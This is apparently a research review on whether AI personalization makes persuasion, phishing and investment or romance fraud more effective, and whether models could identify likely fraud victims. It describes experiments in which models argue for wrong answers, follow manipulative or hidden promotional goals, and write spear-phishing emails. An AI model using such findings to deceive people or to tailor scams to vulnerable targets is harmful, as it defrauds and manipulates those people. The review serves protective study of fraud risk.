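The most quoted evidence that AI personalization works is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of moving toward its view than participants who debated a human without them. That increase would raise an even chance of winning to about 64%, which fits the "roughly two-thirds of trials" reported in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025).

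The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4, given personal facts about its opponents, with human debaters who had no such facts, so it combines the effect of using a model with the effect of the facts. GPT-4 without the facts also did somewhat better than the human debaters, although that gap could be due to chance. The effect of the facts alone is therefore probably smaller than 81.2% and less certain.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". The human debaters did lack that data, but the wording makes it easy to mistake the figure for the effect of personalization alone. The paper's own experiment can't isolate that effect either, because all four groups that read a model's persuasive text get a version tailored to them.

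Tailoring has helped less in other comparisons with untailored AI messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* also describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-written messages changed attitudes, but tailored messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written generic one. Such tests were still uncommon in 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers experiments that compared models with human persuaders, and only one of those experiments explicitly used personalization.

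### A test with 77,000 people

The largest experiment to isolate personalization had 76,977 British participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with the participants about 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

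The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they told the model how strongly the participant agreed at the start and why, in the participant's own words. They also trained some models on earlier conversations that included this information and details such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a separate scoring model used the same data to choose, from at least a dozen candidate replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

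Personalization increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by less than one point for every method. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of the total. Several other changes mattered much more:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
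| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect, in openly available models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

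Two of the persuasion strategies in the experiment depend on knowing the other person, and both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In moral reframing, the model presents its case in terms of the person's core values. In deep canvassing, it asks about the person's views and listens before arguing, much as a romance-baiting operator talks about the target's life before bringing up money.

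But even the models without a profile could respond to everything the participant wrote, and participants wrote several messages each. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having a profile before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting during it. Conversation was more persuasive than a single message by about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. That advantage includes the effect of adapting to the person, but also the effects of more text, more facts and closer attention, so it is a generous estimate of what adaptation added.

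### Five days with and without a memory

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested personalization by varying the information a chatbot had about each participant. Over five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot started afresh each day. A second group's chatbot had a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and recent life events.

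Participants clearly noticed the personalization but did not feel closer to the chatbot because of it. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with a memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Closeness rose over the five days in every group, so time with the chatbot seemed to matter more than personalization. The experiment could have missed a small effect.

After the first session, both personalized groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier session to draw on, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

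There was weak evidence that giving a chatbot a memory could help a fraudster. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a final task and disclosed slightly more about themselves, averaging 3.34 disclosures compared with 3.04. But the first result came from one of many tests, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The second narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues also describe an earlier long-running experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which a memory did not make an AI more appealing but did make people see it more as a friend than as a tool.

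The chatbot in the DeepMind experiment was openly an AI and had no hidden aim. People may expect a chatbot to forget them overnight, but become suspicious if a supposed romantic partner forgets their children's names. Memory could therefore matter more in a romance fraud than it did in the DeepMind experiment, although participants in the seven-day trust experiment readily forgave a forgetful partner.

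### Experiments with deception and money

Some experiments come closer to fraud because the model tries to mislead people or gets them to part with money. None compares a tailored model with an untailored one, but they show how persuasive a model can be without a profile of the person.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a chat partner argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did. In a follow-up that included questions about finance, DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

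Claude may have outperformed the humans partly for reasons that require no knowledge of the reader. It wrote more, with its side of each chat averaging 70 words, compared with 14 for the humans. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and people who read more of these were more likely to comply.

The experiment closest to investment fraud used Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, told 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India that they were testing an investment platform. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. Gemini then argued for one of the funds. In some conversations it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in others it had only the hidden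 goal of promoting that fund. A control group instead read cards that favored one fund. Participants could then keep a real bonus, $1 in the American version, or stake it on the strategy they had chosen.

| | Cards | Gemini with only the goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favored fund, among those who had preferred the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |

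Gemini changed where people put imaginary money much more than it changed what they did with the bonus. Manipulative instructions made no clear difference to either outcome. The increase in staking is an imperfect measure of susceptibility, because people staked the money on their own final strategy, which could differ from Gemini's recommendation. Some had also heard arguments for the safe fund, and moving savings there would not make someone a fraud victim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an earlier trial with 233 people, in which manipulative agents did shift people toward harmful financial and emotional choices, but all the choices were hypothetical.

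In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured real donations. In one of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain what donations achieve, which is the same argument for everyone.

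The same team also had models compete with world-class debaters in arguing about politics. The models were clearly more persuasive, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length at human speed, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against them. Much of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can send. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

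### Why the results disagree

The table converts the main results to standard deviations, a common measure of effect size. The conversions are rough. Those for the two political experiments use an assumed standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Was tailoring the main difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
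| Noar and colleagues | Tailored health materials, or other materials or none | Health behavior | 0.15 | Usually |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4's message, with or without a profile | Political opinion | −0.05 | Yes |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation with or without personalization | Political opinion | 0.02 | Yes |
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | Chatbot with or without a memory | Closeness | 0.03 | Yes |
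| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal facts, or a human without them | Agreement | 0.33 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude or a paid human | Choosing the wrong answer | 0.35 | No |
| Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues | Gemini told to manipulate, or cards | Staking a bonus | 0.23 | No |

Most of the disagreement between studies arises because they make different comparisons. The larger effects come from replacing a human or a set of cards with a model. When only the tailoring changed, the effect was close to zero. The main exceptions are studies of personality matching, which often relied on people's ratings of the messages or used mismatched messages as the comparison.

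A profile may add so little because tailoring helps only if different people respond to different messages. Suppose one argument moves everyone's opinion by 10 points and another moves everyone's by 8. Personal data can't improve on sending everyone the first argument. Suppose instead that each argument moves a different half of the people by 10 points and the other half by 4. Sending everyone the same argument then moves opinion by an average of 7 points, while matching everyone perfectly would raise that to 10. But if the profile identifies the right argument only 60% of the time, the average is 7.6.

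Age, education and party probably aren't much better than that at predicting which argument will work on someone. People's stated reasons for their views should be more informative, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included those in the information they gave their models, and it still helped very little. Perhaps most people respond to much the same political arguments, or perhaps the models learned what they needed within a few messages, so knowing it beforehand helped little.

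GPT-4 in 2024 may have been poor at using a profile, so a newer model could gain more from the same information. *Tailored to you*, the test with the newest chatbots, gives little support to this idea, but its chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone of anything in particular.

### What carries over to fraud

Adding a profile to a model's instructions costs almost nothing, so fraudsters might sensibly tailor every message even if it hardly changed anyone's susceptibility. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 people who replied paid an average of $5,000 each. If tailoring increased readiness to pay among those who replied by 0.02 standard deviations, about 7 more people would pay, bringing in an extra $35,000. An increase of 0.15 would add about 60 people, and an increase of 0.33 almost 160.

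The effect of tailoring on payments to fraudsters is probably not the same size as its effect on political opinion, and there are good reasons to think it could be larger. Adults have heard most arguments about taxes or immigration before, and their opinions rest on years of experience, whereas a lonely person has no settled opinion of a stranger who has just written to them. People also differ more in whom they could fall for than in which arguments about taxes convince them. A suitor who appeals to a devout widow, for example, probably won't appeal to a divorced golfer.

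The strongest evidence against this is that a chatbot's memory did not increase closeness over five days of conversation about relationships, a very personal subject. But that chatbot was an honest adviser. None of the experiments that isolate the effect of tailoring had a model pose as a potential partner, let alone for several weeks, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues leave romance and highly personalized techniques to future research.

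Getting people to pay is also harder than changing their ratings. In the investment experiment, Gemini raised the share of people who switched funds by up to 30 percentage points but the share who staked their bonus by only about 10. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in shopping. An AI could influence which product people chose, depending on how openly and actively it promoted sponsored products, but conversation did not significantly increase the share who bought anything. It is easier for a fraudster to steer an eager investor to a fake platform than to persuade someone who never intended to invest.

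The sums in these experiments were also trivial, and the money was usually a bonus that participants had just received. People may give 20 pence of a bonus to a good cause without much thought, but they will probably think longer, and may ask a relative, before emptying a retirement account.

People don't always pay more when they trust more. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked to chatbots with different personalities about a charity. They found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing their donations. So even if tailoring did make targets trust a fraudster more, they would not necessarily pay more, and a tactic that leaves trust unchanged could still bring in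 money.

The advantage of sending more information applies more to some frauds than to others. In a romance scam, a 300-word reply about cryptocurrency that arrived within a second would reveal that a machine wrote it. To pass as human, a model has to write at roughly human speed, and under that condition it lost its advantage over trained debaters. This limit matters less in staged investment groups, where a dozen fictitious members can all post market news.

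Prolonged contact with a target could help or hurt the fraudster. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, with no similar drop for human persuaders. This suggests that a model would become less persuasive over a long fraud as the target caught its mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to catch in an investment fraud. Quiz takers sometimes already knew the right answer, while the target of an investment fraud sees a website displaying growing profits, which seem to prove that the advice was good.

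## Whether tailored fraudulent messages get more responses

Tailoring hardly changed political opinions, but it seems to matter more in phishing, where deceptive messages try to make people click a link or hand over data. Employers often send staff fake phishing emails as training and count who clicks, so researchers can test tailoring on people during their normal work. Spear phishing tailors each message to one recipient. In the largest trial of AI-written spear phishing, people who received tailored emails were almost twice as likely to click as similar people who received generic ones. The subjects of the emails may explain part of that gap, and clicking is a much smaller step than sending money.

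### A trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested four kinds of email on the staff of TU Braunschweig in Germany. They searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 staff. For most of these 4,010, AI models summarized the search results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a fixed list and wrote an email. The emails were mostly about university matters, such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate. The models were small open ones, mainly versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

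A phishing researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset message that the team adapted from the university's earlier phishing training. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited people to take a survey about communication at the university.

The generic AI email got clicks from 3.7% of recipients and the generic human one from 4.1%. The rate was 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails and 24.2% (24 of 99) for the human-tailored ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization multiplied the click rate by 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the trial, opens with "three times as effective" but later gives a factor of 2.4. Each AI-tailored email cost about $0.03.

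### Recalculating the uplift

The figure of 2.74 overstates the effect of AI tailoring. It includes human-tailored emails as well as AI-tailored ones. Also, only people with public information could get a tailored email, while most people who got a generic email had none. People without public information were less likely to click on a generic email (3.6%) than people with it (5.9%). Perhaps more of their accounts were unused, since emails to them also bounced more often.

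The trial includes a fairer comparison because the researchers randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive a generic email instead of a tailored one. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails and combines the results for the two generic emails.

| Public information about the recipient | AI-tailored email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
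| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Most | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All three groups | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Czybik and colleagues reported an overall click rate of 10.0% for tailored emails because they divided clicks by the number of emails sent. This report uses the number delivered, which gives 10.4%.

Among comparable people, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The control groups were small, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 2.5. On the scale used for the persuasion experiments, the effect is about 0.34 standard deviations, compared with close to zero for the effect of tailoring on political opinions.

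Even the ratio of 1.8 may be too high, because the generic password email closely resembled messages that staff had practiced spotting in the university's earlier training. With only the AI-written survey invitation as the control, the generic rate rises to 6.8% (18 of 264) and the ratio falls to 1.5. If tailoring had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100.

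The tailored and generic emails also had different subjects and senders. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) shows how much the subject can matter. Each of its three phishing emails went to 450 students, and the click rates were 42%, 45% and 78%. The most successful subject got almost twice as many clicks as the least successful, a difference about as large as the effect of tailoring in Braunschweig.

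Choosing a subject to suit the recipient is a form of personalization. But university staff might click on a conference invitation more often than on a password reset even if everyone received the same invitation. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third generic email, an academic invitation that a model wrote without a profile.

### Why the richest profiles did worst

The people with the most public information were the least likely to click, at 6.3%, although they should have been the most likely if personal information makes an email more convincing. Czybik and colleagues think their models handled long profiles badly. A model given only a few facts tended to repeat them, so the email stayed close to what the recipient would recognize, while a model given many facts paraphrased more and drifted from the person's actual work.

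The researchers base this on how many words the source texts, profiles and emails had in common. In the group with the most information, 70% of emails shared few or none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 62% and 65% in the other groups.

These differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halved. The share of a profile's words that appeared in the email was 17 or 18% in all three groups. Profiles in the middle group also reused much less of the original wording than those in the group with the least information, yet people in the two groups clicked about equally often. Another possible explanation is that people with long public profiles already receive many invitations from strangers and ignore most of them. These people clicked on the generic emails about as often as the others did, so they don't seem more cautious in general, but this comparison rests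 on only ten clicks.

The phishing researcher's emails got more than twice the click rate of the models' emails, using the same kind of information and the same senders. Newer models might close that gap. If their emails reached a 24% click rate, that would be about four times the rate for generic emails. But the researcher may have been better at writing phishing emails in general, not just at tailoring them. Testing an untailored email by the same person would have helped to separate these skills.

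### One good email against many tailored ones

A smaller trial, reported in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), included a similar comparison. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12% of people, emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54%, and AI emails that humans checked and sometimes edited got clicks from 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails from profiles that an AI agent had compiled online. The preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), gives the same rates.

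Tailoring may account for only part of the difference between 12% and 54%, because the scam email was a poor control. The researchers had taken it from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it, and it advertised a workshop that cost money. The AI emails were better written and made more attractive offers.

The experts' email is a more useful comparison because everyone in that group received the same one. It described a research project broad enough to suit any discipline and included nothing about the recipient except their name. It did as well as the emails Claude had tailored to each person's work, so a single well-chosen message can match individual tailoring, at least for a group with as much in common as university researchers. Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would work on a larger and more diverse group.

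With only about 25 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The click rates were also unstable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error made the link cover the rest of the text, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13.

About 40% of the people who explained their response to an AI email said the personalization had made them trust it more. But participants may have been unusually receptive, because they had signed up for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing emails. They had also told the researchers their university and field, so a message about their research was unlikely to surprise them.

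An earlier trial suggests that AI was catching up with human experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), emails by GPT-4 got clicks from 30 to 44% of people, while emails that humans designed using established principles of deception got clicks from 69 to 79%. By 2024, the two kinds of email did equally well. The trials had different participants and different expert emails, so they do not measure the improvement precisely.

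*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a thesis from Milan, reports a larger ratio. Eight of 28 people clicked on an AI-tailored email and one of 27 on a generic one. But the groups weren't comparable. The tailored emails went to students who had filled in a form to take part. The generic ones went out about three weeks later, to people on a list supplied by the university's IT department.

Maroni's system started with only an email address, which made accurate tailoring difficult. In a separate test, it chose the right name for an address's owner only about half the time. Two recipients in the trial wrote back to correct mistakes, one about a name and the other about an interest. Such corrections could help a fraudster, who would get both a reply and more accurate information.

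### Changing only what the model knows

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of tailoring in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write phishing emails for each of them at four levels of detail. The first level used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project.

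Participants knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said what they would do with it. Each extra level of detail added 2.4 points to the rating and raised the odds of choosing to click by 28%. Three extra levels roughly double the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). If 10% of people would click on the least tailored email, about 19% would click on the most tailored one.

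That is close to the recalculated ratio from Braunschweig, but it is based on what people said in a survey about phishing, not on what they did at work. The participants had also given the model true information that a fraudster would have to find. Even so, participants said they were suspicious of wrong or vague details and of requests that did not fit how their workplace normally communicated.

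A field trial found no benefit from greeting recipients by first name, one of the simplest forms of tailoring. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, studied simulated phishing emails at an American university with about 9,000 employees. In November 2023, about 6,000 employees received an email written by GPT-4 that seemed to come from their own supervisor and asked for ideas for a holiday event. Half of the emails greeted the recipient by first name, and the other half began "Hi Team". The first-name version got fewer clicks (20.1% against 25.6%), and about 10% of the recipients of each version entered their login details.

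Knowing the recipient may still have helped. Both versions named the right supervisor, which probably mattered more than a first name. When an email about new dining options used only public information about the university, 4.0% of recipients clicked and 0.2% gave their login details. That email also had a less urgent subject, so the difference can't be attributed to the supervisor's name alone.

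The Utrecht thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* suggests that more personalization isn't always better. In a trial at a professional services firm, AI-tailored emails did better than the generic emails the firm had used in the past, but more people completed the requested action when emails were tailored to the organization than when they were tailored to the individual.

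Other large trials tested AI-written messages that were not tailored to individuals. Czybik and colleagues describe one by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 participants, in which AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing emails.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. The emails were based on templates, so this trial did not test individual tailoring either. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one email. Most received more than one, so the rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). Four of the nine emails tested got no clicks, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025).

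The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails, but not whether they do so more often than younger people or more often than they would with human-written ones.

### From a click to a payment

One of the twelve people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Clicking a link takes a second and usually seems harmless, whereas investment and romance fraud require the target to keep agreeing for weeks.

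Clicks do not reliably predict even the next step. The table shows what people did after clicking in the trial by Bethany and colleagues, which also included emails that humans had written a month earlier.

| Email | Clicked | Entered login details | Share of clickers who entered details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from the supervisor, asking for pictures | 37.5% | 7.7% | 21% |
| Human, from human resources, asking for contact details | 15.1% | 6.8% | 45% |
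| GPT-4, from the supervisor, with first name | 20.1% | 9.8% | 49% |
| GPT-4, from the supervisor, "Hi Team" | 25.6% | 10.2% | 40% |
| GPT-4, about dining options | 4.0% | 0.2% | 5% |

The request for pictures got by far the most clicks but fewer login details than either of the supervisor emails GPT-4 wrote. A trial that counted only clicks would have wrongly ranked it above them. Even entering a password is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger.

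To estimate phishers' profits, Heiding and colleagues needed to know how often a click leads to a payment. They concluded that the literature "lacks credible estimates" and borrowed figures from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. They applied the same rate to every kind of email, but the share of clickers who then entered login details in the American trial ranged from 5% to 49%.

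Their profit estimates are better evidence about cost than about susceptibility. Assuming a middling conversion rate and the global average wage, they estimate a profit of $98 an hour from automated AI emails and $1.20 from expert ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from labor costs, since the two kinds of email had almost the same click rate. The estimated difference is probably too large, because the calculation allows half an hour of work for each expert email, although one template served the whole group.

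The click rate alone is not enough to predict how many people will pay. Suppose that a fraudster emails 10,000 people and gets the click rates from Braunschweig, so 585 people click on a generic email or 1,039 on a tailored one. If 2% of those who click eventually pay, tailoring raises the number of victims from about 12 to 21. But the extra 454 people may have clicked only because the email looked like routine work. If only 0.2% of them pay, the number of victims rises from about 12 to 13. Tailoring could also increase payments by more than the click rate suggests, if the details that prompted the click made people more trusting later.

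At $0.03 per email, each extra click in this example costs the fraudster about 66 cents. That is very little compared with what one victim of investment fraud loses, although, as in Herley's model, extra replies also take work to handle.

None of these experiments measured whether AI tailoring makes people more likely to pay. The phishing trials did not offer people an investment or ask them for money, and the experiment in which Gemini promoted an investment fund did not isolate the effect of tailoring.

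The trials are most relevant to the contact stage, and even there a personal detail may work differently. In a workplace email, a correct detail makes the sender seem like a real colleague or a member of the same profession. This may be why tailoring did more for phishing than for political arguments, which don't depend on who sends them. A fake investment adviser could do the same by mentioning a client's real pension provider. But a romance-baiting operator's wrong-number text would no longer look like an accident if it mentioned the recipient's job or hobbies.

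## Who loses money and whether a model could find them

AI could also help fraudsters decide whom to contact. If the people who pay differ from everyone else in ways a model can detect, a fraud organization could target them and take more money without becoming more persuasive. Victims differ from other people on average, but most of the differences are too small to identify who will pay.

### Investment victims and romance victims

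*Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) compared 214 known American victims with 813 other investors. The victims were older and more often men, but they didn't fit the popular image of an isolated and confused old person. They were more materialistic and traded stocks more often. They also bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars, but were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

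Other frauds have quite different victims. In 2010, AARP, an American organization for older people, surveyed 723 victims of several kinds of fraud and 1,509 members of the general public. Investment fraud victims were more likely than the public to be married men with some college education and an income of at least $50,000. Lottery fraud victims were more likely to be single, with less education and lower incomes, so a profile averaged across the two groups would describe neither.

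Romance fraud victims have a third profile. *Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2016) compared 200 of them with 10,723 people who had never lost money to a mass-marketing fraud, all from a British online panel. Of the romance victims, 63% were aged 35 to 54 and 16% were older. They were better educated and more trusting than the comparison group. They also scored higher on sensation seeking, addictive disposition and "urgency", the tendency to act rashly when emotions run high, but greed made no detectable difference.

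Women made up 60% of the romance fraud victims in Whitty's panel and 63% of the whole panel, so the raw numbers hardly support Whitty's description of the typical victim as a woman. Women appear to be at higher risk only after the analysis adjusts for personality and other traits.

Recent figures from a British bank differ from Whitty's survey on victims' ages. People over 55 accounted for 62% of romance fraud cases at Nationwide Building Society, according to The Independent's *Romance scammers increasingly posing as savvy investors, experts claim* (2026). Older victims may be more likely to tell their bank, or fraudsters may have changed their targets in the decade since the survey. Investment scams in Malaysia, by contrast, hit people aged 31 to 50 hardest, according to Sinar Daily's *Investment scams hit Malaysians aged 31 to 50 hardest*.

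| | Investment fraud victims | Romance fraud victims |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older than other investors in the United States, but often middle-aged in Malaysia | Mostly middle-aged in Whitty's panel, mostly over 55 at one British bank |
| Sex | More often men | No clear difference |
| Education | Higher | Higher |
| Financial knowledge | Studies conflict | Little evidence |
| Loneliness | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
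| Impulsivity | Little direct evidence | Higher |
| Risk-taking | More frequent trading | More sensation seeking |
| Cognitive decline | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Recent life events | Changes in money or family circumstances, from interviews | Little direct evidence |

Romance baiting could draw from both groups, but there is little research on its victims. *State-of-the-Art on Sha Zhu Pan Scams*, a review that uses the Chinese name for pig butchering, includes a study based on interviews with six victims and nine police officers.

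### Knowledge, loneliness and age-related decline

Financial knowledge seems to offer little protection. Earlier research summarized by the Stanford Center on Longevity found that investment fraud victims were more financially literate than other people. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a large review of fraud research, describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in Spain. Those with more financial knowledge received more fraudulent offers and were no less likely to become victims. One explanation is that knowledge makes people overconfident. But the evidence is inconsistent. *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) cites a study in which almost 75% of the victims interviewed knew little about investing.

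Victims don't need an appetite for risk either. Bar Lev and colleagues also describe interviews with 31 investment fraud victims, whom the interviewers sorted into four types. The "adventurers", who enjoyed risk, stayed in the schemes longest, but the "providers", who had a low to medium appetite for risk, lost the most. Some interviewees had just become their family's main earner, had stopped work to care for a parent or had a wedding to pay for. A model built to find thrill-seekers would miss cautious people who needed money.

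The evidence on loneliness comes mainly from frauds other than investment and romance fraud. *Who Is Next?* (Kadoya, Khan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 11,218 people in Japan about fraud involving fake bills, loan guarantees and refunds. Each additional point on a five-point loneliness scale was associated with about 22% higher odds of being a victim, so people who were often or always lonely had a little over twice the odds of people who never were. But people who lived with their family also had almost twice the odds of those who didn't. It is much easier to find out whether someone lives alone than whether they feel lonely, but in this survey living alone was associated with lower odds of being a victim.

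Cognitive decline is moderately associated with falling victim to fraud in general. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) compared 51 older Canadians who had been victims of fraud with 100 who hadn't. Victims rated their own memory, language and attention 0.65 standard deviations lower than non-victims did. The study covered 15 common frauds, such as fake lotteries and miracle health products, but not romance fraud. No participant had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment, and the two groups did not differ detectably in age, education, living arrangements or trust in others.

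Judges and colleagues report that each extra point on the cognitive score multiplies the odds of being a victim by 0.93, so a 10-point drop roughly doubles the odds (1/0.93¹⁰ ≈ 2.1). They greatly overstate this effect when they say that such a drop makes someone about 11 times more likely to be a victim.

Some risk factors last only a few weeks. *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*, from the Keck School of Medicine of USC, describes a study in which researchers questioned the same older adults repeatedly. People tended to be more vulnerable to exploitation two weeks after a social upset. One of the researchers advises families to watch for events such as a close friend's death or an argument with a relative. Some of the investment victims whom Bar Lev and colleagues describe had also gained or lost money shortly before the fraudster contacted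 them. To exploit such events, a fraudster would have to learn of them soon after they happened, and a fixed profile of someone's age and personality would not reveal them.

### Why profiles can mislead

Most of these studies compare people who have already lost money with people who haven't, so the fraud itself could have caused some of the differences. Victims who feel foolish may rate their memory lower, and a large loss can make people lonely or anxious about money. The romance fraud victims in Whitty's study scored lower on kindness, which she had not expected. Her measure of kindness included helping neighbors and calling friends who were ill, and she suggests the criminals may have isolated the victims from the people around them.

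Victim profiles also don't separate being targeted from being susceptible. In the survey of American investors, 42% of victims made at least five investment decisions a year, compared with 11% of other investors. If every decision carries the same small risk of fraud, people who make more decisions will become victims more often, even if any single fraudulent offer is no more likely to persuade them.

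The Japanese survey shows the problem clearly because Kadoya and colleagues counted people as victims even if they had encountered a fraud but lost no money, for example by hanging up in time. Another Japanese study, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, found that older men scored higher than older women on a measure of vulnerability, although women make up 65.3% of fraud victims over 65 in police figures. The paper's explanations include that more older women are home during the day to answer the phone and that vulnerable men may be less likely to report a loss.

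Under-reporting can distort estimates of who loses money in either direction. According to Hanoch and colleagues, close to 90% of victims do not report the crime to any agency. In most surveys, older people report fewer frauds than younger people, but 20 years of payment records seized from mail fraud operations suggest the opposite. In those records, the odds that a victim would respond to another scam rose with age. Older people may hide their losses for fear of losing control of their money, or may never realize they were defrauded.

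Trying the same deception on everyone separates susceptibility from exposure better than surveying past victims, because the results don't depend on whom criminals chose to contact. Hanoch and colleagues describe a field study in which researchers contacted 644 older Americans about an invented data breach at a fictitious government agency. About 16% gave the caller private information, and neither income nor education made a detectable difference. The study asked for information rather than money.

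Victim profiles are unstable, as the findings on education show. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes two analyses of the same long-running American survey. In both, victims were more depressed than other people, but they had less education in one and more in the other. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* found that online fraud victims in China were younger and less educated than other people, and that sex made no difference.

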